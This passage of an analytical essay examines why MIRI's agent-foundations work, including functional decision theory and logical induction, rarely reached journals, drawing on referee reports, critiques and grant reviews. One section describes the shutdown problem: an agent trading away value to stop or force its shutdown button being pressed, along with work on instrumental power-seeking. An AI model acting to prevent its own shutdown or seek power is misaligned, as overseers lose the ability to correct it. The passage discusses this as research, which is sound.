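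After the logical induction paper, TARK accepted another agent-foundations paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023). They point out that the usual assumption of a logically all-knowing agent leads to contradictions if the environment can contain a description of the agent, as it does when other players predict what the agent will do. Their proposed agent treats each efficiently computable hypothesis as a promise of reward, tests every hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those that deliver the promised reward. They also prove a theorem about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against each other, but they describe their main contribution as "a sensible theory of rationality", which is very nearly "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y".

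Soares wrote his footnote more than a year after TARK had published a paper on logical induction that he co-wrote. TARK counts AI among its fields, so either he didn't consider it an AI venue or he meant something more than acceptance. The second reading fits better with his apology for his own papers. As for competent review, TARK's community has studied logically limited reasoners for decades, and its referees are more likely than NeurIPS's to know why the problem is hard.

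Still, both papers contain theorems, so they don't show that TARK would accept a bare definition or an essay like *Embedded Agency*. TARK also meets only every other year, which is slow for a field that argues in comment threads. Its founder, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, has died. Schipper (2026), in *Special Issue in Memory of Joseph Y. Halpern*, credits him with connecting game theorists to logic, AI and philosophy, and it isn't obvious who will take over that role.

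### When proofs become cheap

At most of these venues, a theorem is the main sign of a contribution. AI systems now prove theorems in large numbers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new lower bounds on the size of certain arithmetic circuits and a proof that a problem related to cryptography is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI also describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu worked with GPT-5 on a problem in optimization, one of COLT's topics. He and several others had failed to solve it years earlier.

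Another example close to learning theory comes from statistics. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro took about 90 minutes to disprove a 30-year-old conjecture about a standard method for limiting false discoveries. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the actual rate could reach 0.104. The older GPT-5.5 had found nothing after about 20 hours. The statistician Will Fithian called the conjecture the most interesting open problem in his area.

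In September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that there will be so many true-or-false verdicts that no time is left for this work. Their view of what theorems are for is close to Soares's, though they don't object to treating famous problems as landmarks.

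Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs in the same way. Even if he is right, a conference that rewards only the proof gives mathematicians no reason to do that interpretive work.

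COLT and ALT have so far changed their disclosure rules more than their standards. COLT's 2026 *Call for Papers* allowed authors to use language models for mathematics and encouraged them to mention any "imaginative proof" a model had supplied. Authors remained responsible for correctness, which they could demonstrate by rewriting the analysis in a suitable form. COLT has promised a policy for 2027 but has not yet published it. ALT's 2026 *Submission instructions* contained no such policy, but ALT now strongly encourages authors to disclose AI-generated mathematical arguments.

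The theorem requirement used to filter out weak definitions, partly because proofs took so long that few people would spend six months proving things about a definition they didn't believe in. Now an author can attach ten correct theorems to a bad definition in an afternoon. Reviewers could respond by paying more attention to whether the question and the definitions are good, which would help deconfusion work. This kind of judgment already matters for problems that AI systems attempt. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, some ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine. But reviewers could also be overwhelmed by correct but pointless papers, which seems more likely in the short run because judging a definition takes as long as it ever did.

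Proofs that are easy to produce are at least useful to people who write definitions. The existence theorem for logical inductors would be just as valuable if a machine had found it, because it would still show that the criterion isn't contradictory. Someone with a new definition of trust between agents could list a dozen consequences a good definition should have and get a model to prove or refute each one. A paper reporting both the failures and the successes would give referees some evidence about the definition itself.

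## What philosophy journals count as a contribution

Philosophy journals publish papers without theorems or experiments, so a good clarification could in principle be enough. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the academic decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz says a paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He had refereed a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which the journal rejected, and he thought it met only the first standard. He made his report public because both men are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has had trouble inside it.

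### Functional decision theory

Most decision theorists defend one of two accounts of rational choice. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one the agent expects to have the best effects. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed, whether or not it causes anything good. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third account, FDT, in which the agent treats her decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best result. Anyone who predicts her accurately has, in effect, computed the same function, so she reasons as if the prediction will match whatever she chooses.

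One of Schwarz's examples is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000, and the right box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player can see what is in both boxes and can take both or only the right one. A demon who is very good at predicting people has already put the million in the right box if she expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

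A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the demon has already filled them and the left one adds $1,000. A follower of FDT takes only the right box, whatever it contains. If her decision function gave the output "take both", the demon would probably have foreseen it and left the right box empty. Suppose the demon is right 99% of the time and each player would act the same way whatever he saw. The average winnings are then:

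- right box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

The order reverses if one groups the players by what they see. When they see a full right box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 and the others with $1,000,000. When they see an empty one, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. Much of the dispute about FDT is over whether the comparison that matters is within these groups or across all players.

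Yudkowsky and Soares support the first comparison with an argument about promises. Before the demon makes her prediction, a follower of CDT would sign a binding promise to take one box, because signing would cause the demon to put the million in that box. Once the contents of the boxes are fixed, the same person wants to break the promise. A follower of FDT never needs the promise, because she acts as she would have promised to act.

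### The referee's objections

Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong and calls its advice in such cases "insane". He says that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises, and that his own disagreement is no reason to reject a paper: "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers." He advised the editors to accept a resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round, but he thinks it could probably have been published after a few more.

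He seems to have mostly kept his disagreement with FDT separate from his grounds for rejection, since a supporter of FDT could have made most of the same complaints.

Several complaints concern the literature. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce developed versions of CDT that rate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. In much of the manuscript, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to rate acts the same way and to disagree only about what would happen. They suggested that a player who took only the empty right box would find a million dollars in it. If they meant this, FDT is a version of CDT with a strange reading of "would", and they needed to defend that reading. Elsewhere they asked the agent to suppose instead that FDT itself always gives a certain output. Schwarz recommended keeping only the second formulation.

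He also asked how FDT differs from two earlier theories with the same motivation, David Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. The manuscript he read mentioned neither. The version now online cites a later work by Gauthier in a list of similar ideas, along with work by Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn.

The manuscript's criticisms of rival theories were also a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares fault EDT over an imaginary case where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking there, since wanting to smoke would be a sign of the lesion. But Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that a case where EDT really gives such advice would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that CDT makes agents imagine logically impossible situations. Schwarz replied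 that this isn't true of the versions by David Lewis, Joyce or Brian Skyrms, and that the manuscript discussed only Judea Pearl's comparatively sketchy one. He knows of no case in which a properly stated CDT goes wrong. A deconfusion paper is meant to clear up its readers' confusion, but Schwarz, an expert on the problem, didn't think he had been confused.

The other main group of complaints concerns missing formal detail. If an agent's decision function outputs "take one box", then the statement that it outputs "take both" is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. FDT requires the agent to work out what would probably happen if that statement were true. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions to reach a contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the right box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

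Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as the main open question for their theory. It is closely related to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent goes wrong by treating "if I take the 5" as ordinary logical implication. In agent foundations, it is normal to publish a framework with an unsolved problem like this and say what the problem is. Schwarz worried that Yudkowsky and Soares said so little about it, since without an answer nobody can calculate what FDT recommends. He suggested that an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here", which is an ordinary possibility, and he couldn't see why they had chosen an impossible supposition.

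Both groups of complaints apply to the use of Joyce's representation theorem. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain basic conditions acts as if they were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares said they could borrow Joyce's, but his theorem assumes that when an agent supposes she performs an act, she becomes certain that she performs it. This assumption can fail under FDT. Someone who follows FDT would refuse to pay a blackmailer, because people known to refuse seldom receive threats. But on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, there is probably no threat for her to refuse, so she can't be certain that she refuses one. Schwarz would have let Yudkowsky and Soares omit a representation theorem, but he objected to their claim to have one.

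This was a competent review. Schwarz restated the theory more clearly than the manuscript had, and criticized most strongly the gap that its authors also considered the most important.

### Replies from the theory's defenders

Defenders of FDT replied in the LessWrong comments on *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. One set aside Schwarz's reasons for rejecting the paper and argued that his blackmail case is impossible. If blackmailers predict perfectly, they never threaten anyone who would refuse, so it doesn't matter how a refuser would fare. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares also apply their conclusion to blackmailers who sometimes make mistakes, in which case some refusers are threatened and suffer for refusing. Schwarz confirmed that he had meant cases of this kind.

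A commenter called dxu replied, more interestingly, that an outcome can depend on something that never happens. Suppose the predictor Omega pays you $500 if it expects you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The game never takes place, but its hypothetical result decides whether you get the money. Similarly, someone who seems to be facing a blackmailer may exist only as a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. By refusing, she makes it likely that the real person never gets a threat.

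Another commenter in the thread raised a dilemma. If the person might be a conscious simulation, CDT can also recommend refusing, because her refusal could cause the real person to escape. If she is supposed to doubt whether she exists at all, the paper relies on a large philosophical assumption that it neither states nor defends. The commenter thought it premature to blame the paper's failure to persuade philosophers on their rigidity. This is a good point, since referees can assess only the argument on the page.

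Schwarz later wrote that dxu had misunderstood him. He had claimed that FDT is counterintuitive, that the arguments for it are unpersuasive, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper left it underdeveloped and badly presented. FDT's defenders mostly disputed the first two claims, but the third had kept the paper from being published.

### The version that a leading journal accepted

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends functional decision theory (FDT) and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, so FDT itself was publishable.

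The most obvious difference is the co-author, Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist then at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented an earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, where they could hear from the sort of people who would later referee it. The published journal article lists Levinstein first.

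The framing also differs. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce "an entirely new decision theory" meant to unify decision theory with game theory, make sense of voting, resist extortion and provide a new account of counterfactual reasoning. Levinstein and Soares start from a dispute their readers already know, between EDT and CDT, and add some new counterexamples before offering FDT as a way to handle the counterexamples to both theories. In one of their examples the best action is "causally dominated", meaning that some other action would do better whatever the facts outside the agent's control.

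"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a case that Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. If he plans to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so CDT favors fleeing. As soon as he plans to flee, he expects Death in Aleppo, so CDT favors staying. A follower of FDT expects Death to match his choice either way, so he stays and saves the cost of the journey. The case suits a journal article because supporters of CDT already regarded it as awkward and had spent decades responding to it.

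The published abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also drops "fatal" from the claim that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", which appears in an author's manuscript and in the draft abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2017). Whoever removed the word, the change addresses one of Schwarz's complaints, that supporters of each theory don't accept that the familiar cases refute it. But the published abstract still says that followers of FDT "outperform" the others, which Schwarz had also criticized and different referees evidently allowed.

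The two papers differ in length and content as well as framing, and they went to different referees, probably at different journals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of framing. Still, the published article is evidence that a philosophy journal can accept deconfusion, because it mainly proposes a way to understand rational choice. The article also gave FDT a place in the literature. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, list FDT among the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem, though it helps that one of them had co-written the article defending it.

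### Why academic decision theorists paid little attention

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) to help bridge a long-running gap he saw between academic decision theorists and the rationality community that grew up around LessWrong. Many people in that community took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and rarely discussed it in public. MacAskill comes closest to explaining their silence when he says that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT or EDT.

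He compares the two games to two questions about chess: what counts as winning, and how to play well. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly and needs rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime. A supporter of CDT can agree that it is wise to become or build an agent that takes one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. If that is the whole disagreement, academics had little reason to treat FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT.

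MacAskill also objected to FDT's content. In his best-known case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, which the agent can see. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never face another predictor. FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death, because if the agent's decision function output Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks that when agents know exactly what they will get from each option, any plausible theory must recommend the better one.

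Abram Demski answered him in the comments, comparing the complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favor, loses, and calls the bet irrational. Agents who would take Left save $100 in every case but one in a trillion trillion. Demski judges a policy by its expected result before the agent learns which situation she is in. The two sides differ on whether an agent should still follow that policy when she can see the bomb. The gambling comparison doesn't settle this, because a gambler who has lost can no longer take the money back.

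The exchange was more productive on presentation. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that FDT does best in all "fair" problems, but MacAskill complained that they couldn't define fairness. Demski agreed that their paper had "dropped the ball", since it could have defined the term precisely in a simple setting. He added that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for several theories, and that Wei Dai's earlier updateless decision theory (UDT) states the aim more clearly. MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentioned the standard of success Demski had given him. Demski's comments in defence of FDT supplied the sort of clarification Schwarz had asked for as a referee.

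Demski has since argued against the view that the two camps are asking different questions. *Coherent Care* describes an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, which makes advice bad if it sets one of those decisions against the rest. He would define a decision problem as a process that one can put a decision procedure into and run. One can then check whether the situation could arise for that procedure. For example, everyone who follows CDT would smoke in the lesion case, so the statistics linking smoking to the lesion can't hold among them. He admits that UDT has the disadvantage of needing a starting set of probabilities from somewhere, while CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs.

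Others blame how the work was presented. Wei Dai, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggests that MIRI "perhaps mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest in a set of new puzzles. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes treating the disputed cases as cooperation with one's past self, and presents this as less counterintuitive and identical in practice. Dai's suggestion fits philosophy journals well, since philosophers regularly publish papers that make a problem harder. Presenting FDT as a set of new puzzles is also close to the opposite of claiming "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y".

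Better presentation has not won functional decision theory (FDT) many supporters so far. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) jokes that the theory has no academic supporters. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. Neither the post nor the comment offers a survey. A journal can still publish a theory that almost nobody believes, as the *Journal of Philosophy* did.

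### A theory that endorses itself

The argument about promises suggests testing a decision theory formally by asking whether its followers would want to switch to another one. Before Newcomb's demon makes her prediction, followers of CDT would want to switch. UDT's supporters had long thought that its followers would not, but Demski and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Trust*, dated March 2025, that they knew of no published proof. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of the project, mentions an earlier, limited result for a related theory based on logical induction.

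An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does what she would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation she is in. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks her for $10. On tails, it gives her $100 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who pays on heads gains an average of $45 per flip, so a follower of UDT pays even after learning that the coin landed heads, when she can no longer gain anything by paying.

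The proof that such an agent wouldn't modify herself assumes that her payoff depends only on her outward behavior. Demski and colleagues call problems that meet this condition fair. The transparent boxes are fair, because the demon responds only to what a player would do, but MacAskill's imagined world that burns followers of FDT at the stake is unfair. About eight years after Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, this definition filled part of the gap that MacAskill and Schwarz had pointed out. It doesn't show that UDT is right, because supporters of CDT can answer, as Schwarz did on their behalf, that no problem is fair if the payoff also depends on boxes that somebody else has already filled.

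It is hard to say whether a philosophy journal would accept *Understanding Trust*. The paper describes its results as "mathematical sketches" and was posted online, and a later paper by Demski appeared in the proceedings of the ILIAD conference. A decision theorist would find the question of self-endorsement familiar, but a referee with Schwarz's standards would probably want the paper to defend its definition of fairness against the obvious objection.

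### The shutdown problem

Work on the shutdown problem has been easier to publish in philosophy. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong posed the problem in *Corrigibility*, a paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value from finishing its work and 4 from shutting down. It will give up anything less than 6 units to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. If its designers raise the value of shutting down to 12, it will give up anything less than 2 units to get someone to press the button. Setting both values to 10 makes the agent indifferent, but only until it learns something that changes one of them.

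The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the problem in *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents who satisfy some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when they must give up something else they value. Decision theorists had already argued about several such conditions, including completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley favors dropping completeness. Adding a small bonus to one option makes an indifferent agent prefer that option, but an agent that simply lacks a preference between shutting down now and shutting down later will still lack one.

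Thornley presented the shutdown problem roughly the way Dai wished MIRI had presented FDT. He gave decision theorists a puzzle in their own vocabulary without asking them to abandon their theories first. The theorems make the difficulty exact, but the main contribution is the puzzle, which is still recognizably MIRI's. Demski and colleagues cite both papers when they discuss AI systems that are content to let people correct them.

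*Philosophical Studies* has published other work on questions from agent foundations. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson consider giving an AI system the final goal of being shut down. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to seek power, a question Turner and colleagues addressed in a NeurIPS paper. Gallow finds some tendency to keep options open, but thinks it gives only weak support to fears of catastrophe. These papers analyze arguments and concepts at greater length than NeurIPS's nine-page limit would easily allow.

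### Odds and delays

Schwarz, an insider, estimates that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, about a fifth of the rate at NeurIPS. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence about whether a journal is open to a kind of work, since even a paper with twice the usual chance of acceptance would be rejected nine times in ten.

Authors can also normally submit a paper to only one philosophy journal at a time. With an independent 5% chance at each, a paper sent to ten journals in turn would have a 40% chance of acceptance somewhere. If each journal took four months to decide, going through all ten would take more than three years.

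The two papers on FDT give some idea of the pace of journal publication. MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March 2017, and the journal published it in May 2020. That interval may include time spent on revisions or submissions to other journals, so it isn't a measure of review time. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper went through at least two rounds of review without being accepted. On LessWrong, by contrast, readers could reply to MacAskill's critique as soon as he posted it. For researchers who think they have little time before AI becomes dangerous, three years is a long time to wait for a credential that their own community doesn't require.

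### Prior literature as a toll or a test

Critics often accuse alignment researchers of ignoring earlier work, and researchers outside academia can reasonably suspect that long bibliographies serve mainly to keep them out. Some of what Schwarz asked for does look like a barrier to outsiders. Learning the many formulations of CDT takes months, and a reader who only wants to know how to design an AI system may not care which one Sobel preferred.

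But most of his objections about the literature concerned whether the paper's claims were true. Yudkowsky and Soares said that CDT makes agents imagine impossible situations, and a reader can't check that without looking at the main versions of CDT. They also said that a theorem of Joyce's carries over to FDT, but the theorem's first conditions appear to rule that out.

The request to compare FDT with its predecessors is the clearest test of its novelty. In Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), which Yudkowsky and Soares list among similar ideas, agents already act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act, given their initial beliefs. Gauthier had argued in the 1980s for judging choices by the dispositions behind them. Either approach can recommend taking one box or refusing a blackmailer. FDT adds the claim that a choice and a prediction of it are outputs of the same mathematical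 function, so an agent should reason about both by imagining that function with a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares had no worked-out account of this part. A careful comparison with the earlier theories would have shown them, before any referee did, that their paper's originality depended on its least finished part.

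## Other reasons the work stayed out of academic venues

A lack of suitable venues is only one possible reason why so little agent-foundations research appears in journals and proceedings. Schwarz mostly blamed the manuscript for the rejection of the paper he refereed. MIRI may have chosen to keep its results private, its papers may have been too weak, or its researchers may have had little to gain from publishing. Each explanation implies something different about what MIRI submitted and how reviewers reacted.

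### The decision to keep results private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares explained that MIRI was in a hurry and that writing up results took time away from research. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas. He compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and argued that most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the few equations into which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them.

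Researchers also feared that publishing would help people build more capable AI before anyone could make it safe. Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of one rounded number, so the square root of 2 becomes "between 1.41 and 1.42". This guards against rounding errors but makes nothing faster, so publishing it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict whether a new idea about agency would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

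Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose possible misuse they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. These informal reports came from people who liked the policy, and they are better evidence for private brainstorming than for withholding finished results.

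MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, reduce feedback from outside, and give donors less to judge MIRI by. It also expected other people's research to progress more slowly without its insights, and keeping secrets to take effort. Readers raised similar worries in comments on the copy of the announcement that Bensinger (2018) posted as *On MIRI's new research directions*. Alex Turner, who was working towards a dissertation on limiting what agents do, wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's unpublished insights. Another commenter called the policy very bad for building a field, but sensible for a group that cared only about its own research progress.

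If the policy were the main cause of the thin record, MIRI should have published steadily before 2018 and much less afterwards. It did submit papers before 2018. Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) cites four conference papers and two workshop papers by MIRI researchers from 2014 to 2016. Two of the conference papers were at a specialist conference on artificial general intelligence, and another was at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a much more mainstream venue.

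The UAI paper, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, addresses a version of Emmy's problem in games. Two players who learn about each other by Bayesian reasoning must each start by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. If each considers every computable strategy, the best response is generally not computable, so neither player's real strategy is among those the other considers. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. It clears up a confusion and proves a substantial theorem, and a selective conference accepted it.

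MIRI had less success with IJCAI, a large general AI conference. In 2016 Soares expected Open Philanthropy's reviewers to react much as IJCAI's had. By his account, IJCAI's reviewers found the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but couldn't tell whether the work had been hard, what problem it solved or what it was for. This roughly fits his later footnote about AI venues. Soares was summarizing the reviews from memory, though, and he doesn't say which paper they concerned.

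MIRI's researchers still published some work from 2018 on. *Embedded Agency* appeared online at about the time of the announcement, the *Journal of Philosophy* published the article on FDT in 2020, and TARK accepted a paper that Demski co-wrote in 2023. The policy applied most clearly to MIRI's newer projects, which involved building software, but papers on the older topics were affected too. Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem, and that a paper about it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. More than six years later, Demski and colleagues still knew of no published proof of a closely related claim, that followers of UDT wouldn't modify themselves.

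In 2024 MIRI turned to public communication and policy, and its agent-foundations team left to continue the work elsewhere. Demski's work since then doesn't look like the release of a backlog of academic papers, which might have followed the team's departure if secrecy had been the main obstacle. He and his colleagues posted *Understanding Trust* online, and a later paper of his went to the ILIAD proceedings. This evidence covers only one researcher over two years, and people who leave an organization may still keep its old results private.

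The policy therefore explains part of the work's absence from academic venues after 2018, but not its earlier absence. The policy also isn't fully separate from the lack of a venue. In a footnote to the policy's announcement, Soares called that lack perhaps his main discomfort with trying to publish academic papers.

### Weak papers

If MIRI's papers were simply weak, careful readers should have found mistakes or trivial results in them, and MIRI's stronger papers should have done better. The best evidence on this is Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant review, which gave the papers more attention than almost any journal gives its submissions. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote the outside reviews. Each of the four written papers also went to two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Daniel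 Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had read.

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on higher-order logic was a clear exception, and an unfinished draft by Kosoy on approximation algorithms got very mixed reviews. The total output seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers stressed the lack of a supervisor because they thought a supervised student would get much more done.

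They also doubted that the research mattered for safety, and agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering giving it $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 its largest grant to date.

A different sample could have represented MIRI better. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to judge what additional hires might contribute. Logical induction, the strongest result, got no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Soares had also suggested the UAI paper, but Open Philanthropy didn't include it. He gave it at least a 40% chance of impressing an outside reviewer, a higher chance than he gave any paper the reviewers read.

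Comparing MIRI with a graduate student also partly assumes an answer to the question at issue, because it measures how much someone produced and how hard it was to produce. A researcher who spends two years finding the right question and two days answering it would do badly on that measure, even if the question was worth the two years.

But many of the complaints in the reviews that Open Philanthropy published were not about difficulty. One outside reviewer of the paper on delayed feedback listed nine relevant papers and theses, some of which MIRI had missed, and said MIRI had misdescribed one it did cite by treating its results as limited to bounded delays. The other outside reviewer, by contrast, thought the problem was so new that there was no earlier work to build on.

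The first reviewer also asked why MIRI hadn't used the standard method, which gives more weight to predictors that have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. Suppose outcomes arrive in runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A fair coin flip determines whether each run is all ones or all zeros, and nobody sees any of a run's outcomes until it ends. The right forecast for every upcoming run is a 50% chance of ones.

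Now suppose the run of 1,000 turns out to be all ones. A predictor that always gives "1" has been wrong at most 111 times in 1,111, so its total squared error is at most 111. One that always gives 50% has a squared error of 0.25 each time, or about 278 in total. The standard method therefore follows the first predictor and forecasts ones for the next 10,000 outcomes, although they are just as likely to be all zeros. The reviewer had missed this argument, or MIRI had failed to make it clear.

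An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that its algorithm takes double-exponential time. An algorithm that takes 2^(2^n) steps, for example, needs about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Soares answered that the existing ideal reasoners couldn't be computed at all, so he regarded "doubly exponential" as progress. This is a reasonable reply for someone studying what is possible in principle, but it wouldn't satisfy a reviewer who wanted help for decision makers with limited time.

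Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the gap between MIRI and the advisers over priorities. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Journal referees wouldn't have to settle either disagreement.

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for. Soares gave the delayed-feedback paper only an 8% chance of a good outside review. Correctly predicting bad reviews doesn't show that the reviewers misunderstood the work, since anyone who thought the papers were weak would have predicted the same. Soares's wrong predictions are more informative. He expected no serious flaws in the proofs, but the delayed-feedback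 paper's main proof had gaps. He also expected the logic paper to be unimpressive without its AI motivation, but a specialist admired its technique. Both errors suggest that the papers' quality affected the reviews more than he had allowed for.

The response to logical induction supports the same conclusion. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed that work very positively. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left it skeptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A review by one anonymous researcher who was already interested in AI safety is limited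 evidence. Still, both TARK and a skeptical funder responded when MIRI produced a better result.

### What each side says about the other

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), who organize the Iliad conferences, report similar complaints from both sides in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. Some academics consider alignment research sloppy, and think alignment researchers are ignorant of earlier work, prone to repeating it and unwilling to engage with their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers consider academic work slow and incremental, and think academics are obsessed with credentials, avoid the hard problems and are reluctant to criticize misleading work in public. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see "substantial truth" in many of these criticisms but think they are often poorly targeted.

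The charge about earlier work has the best support. It came up in both the 2016 reviews and Schwarz's report, and the reviewers named specific papers and theories. One 2016 reviewer went further after glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, writing that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer admitted to not having read those papers carefully, and was enthusiastic about the general area.

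Critics are also right that academic publishing is slow, but the cause isn't peculiar to academia. The first issue of the ILIAD proceedings took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers, a delay its own organizers called "silly". Careful reading takes time, and the people able to do it are busy with their own research.

Each side's behavior probably makes the other's complaint more accurate. Authors who expect months of review by people who don't understand their work don't submit it, so no reviewer tells them about the decades-old theorem that already covers half the paper. An academic who later finds the paper online then sees another example of sloppy work.

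### Little need for academic credit

MIRI's researchers were paid by donors, so they had less need for the publications that university researchers rely on to get jobs and grants. If this explains why the work stayed out of academic venues, people with academic careers should have published on similar questions more often, and MIRI's income should not have depended on journal publications.

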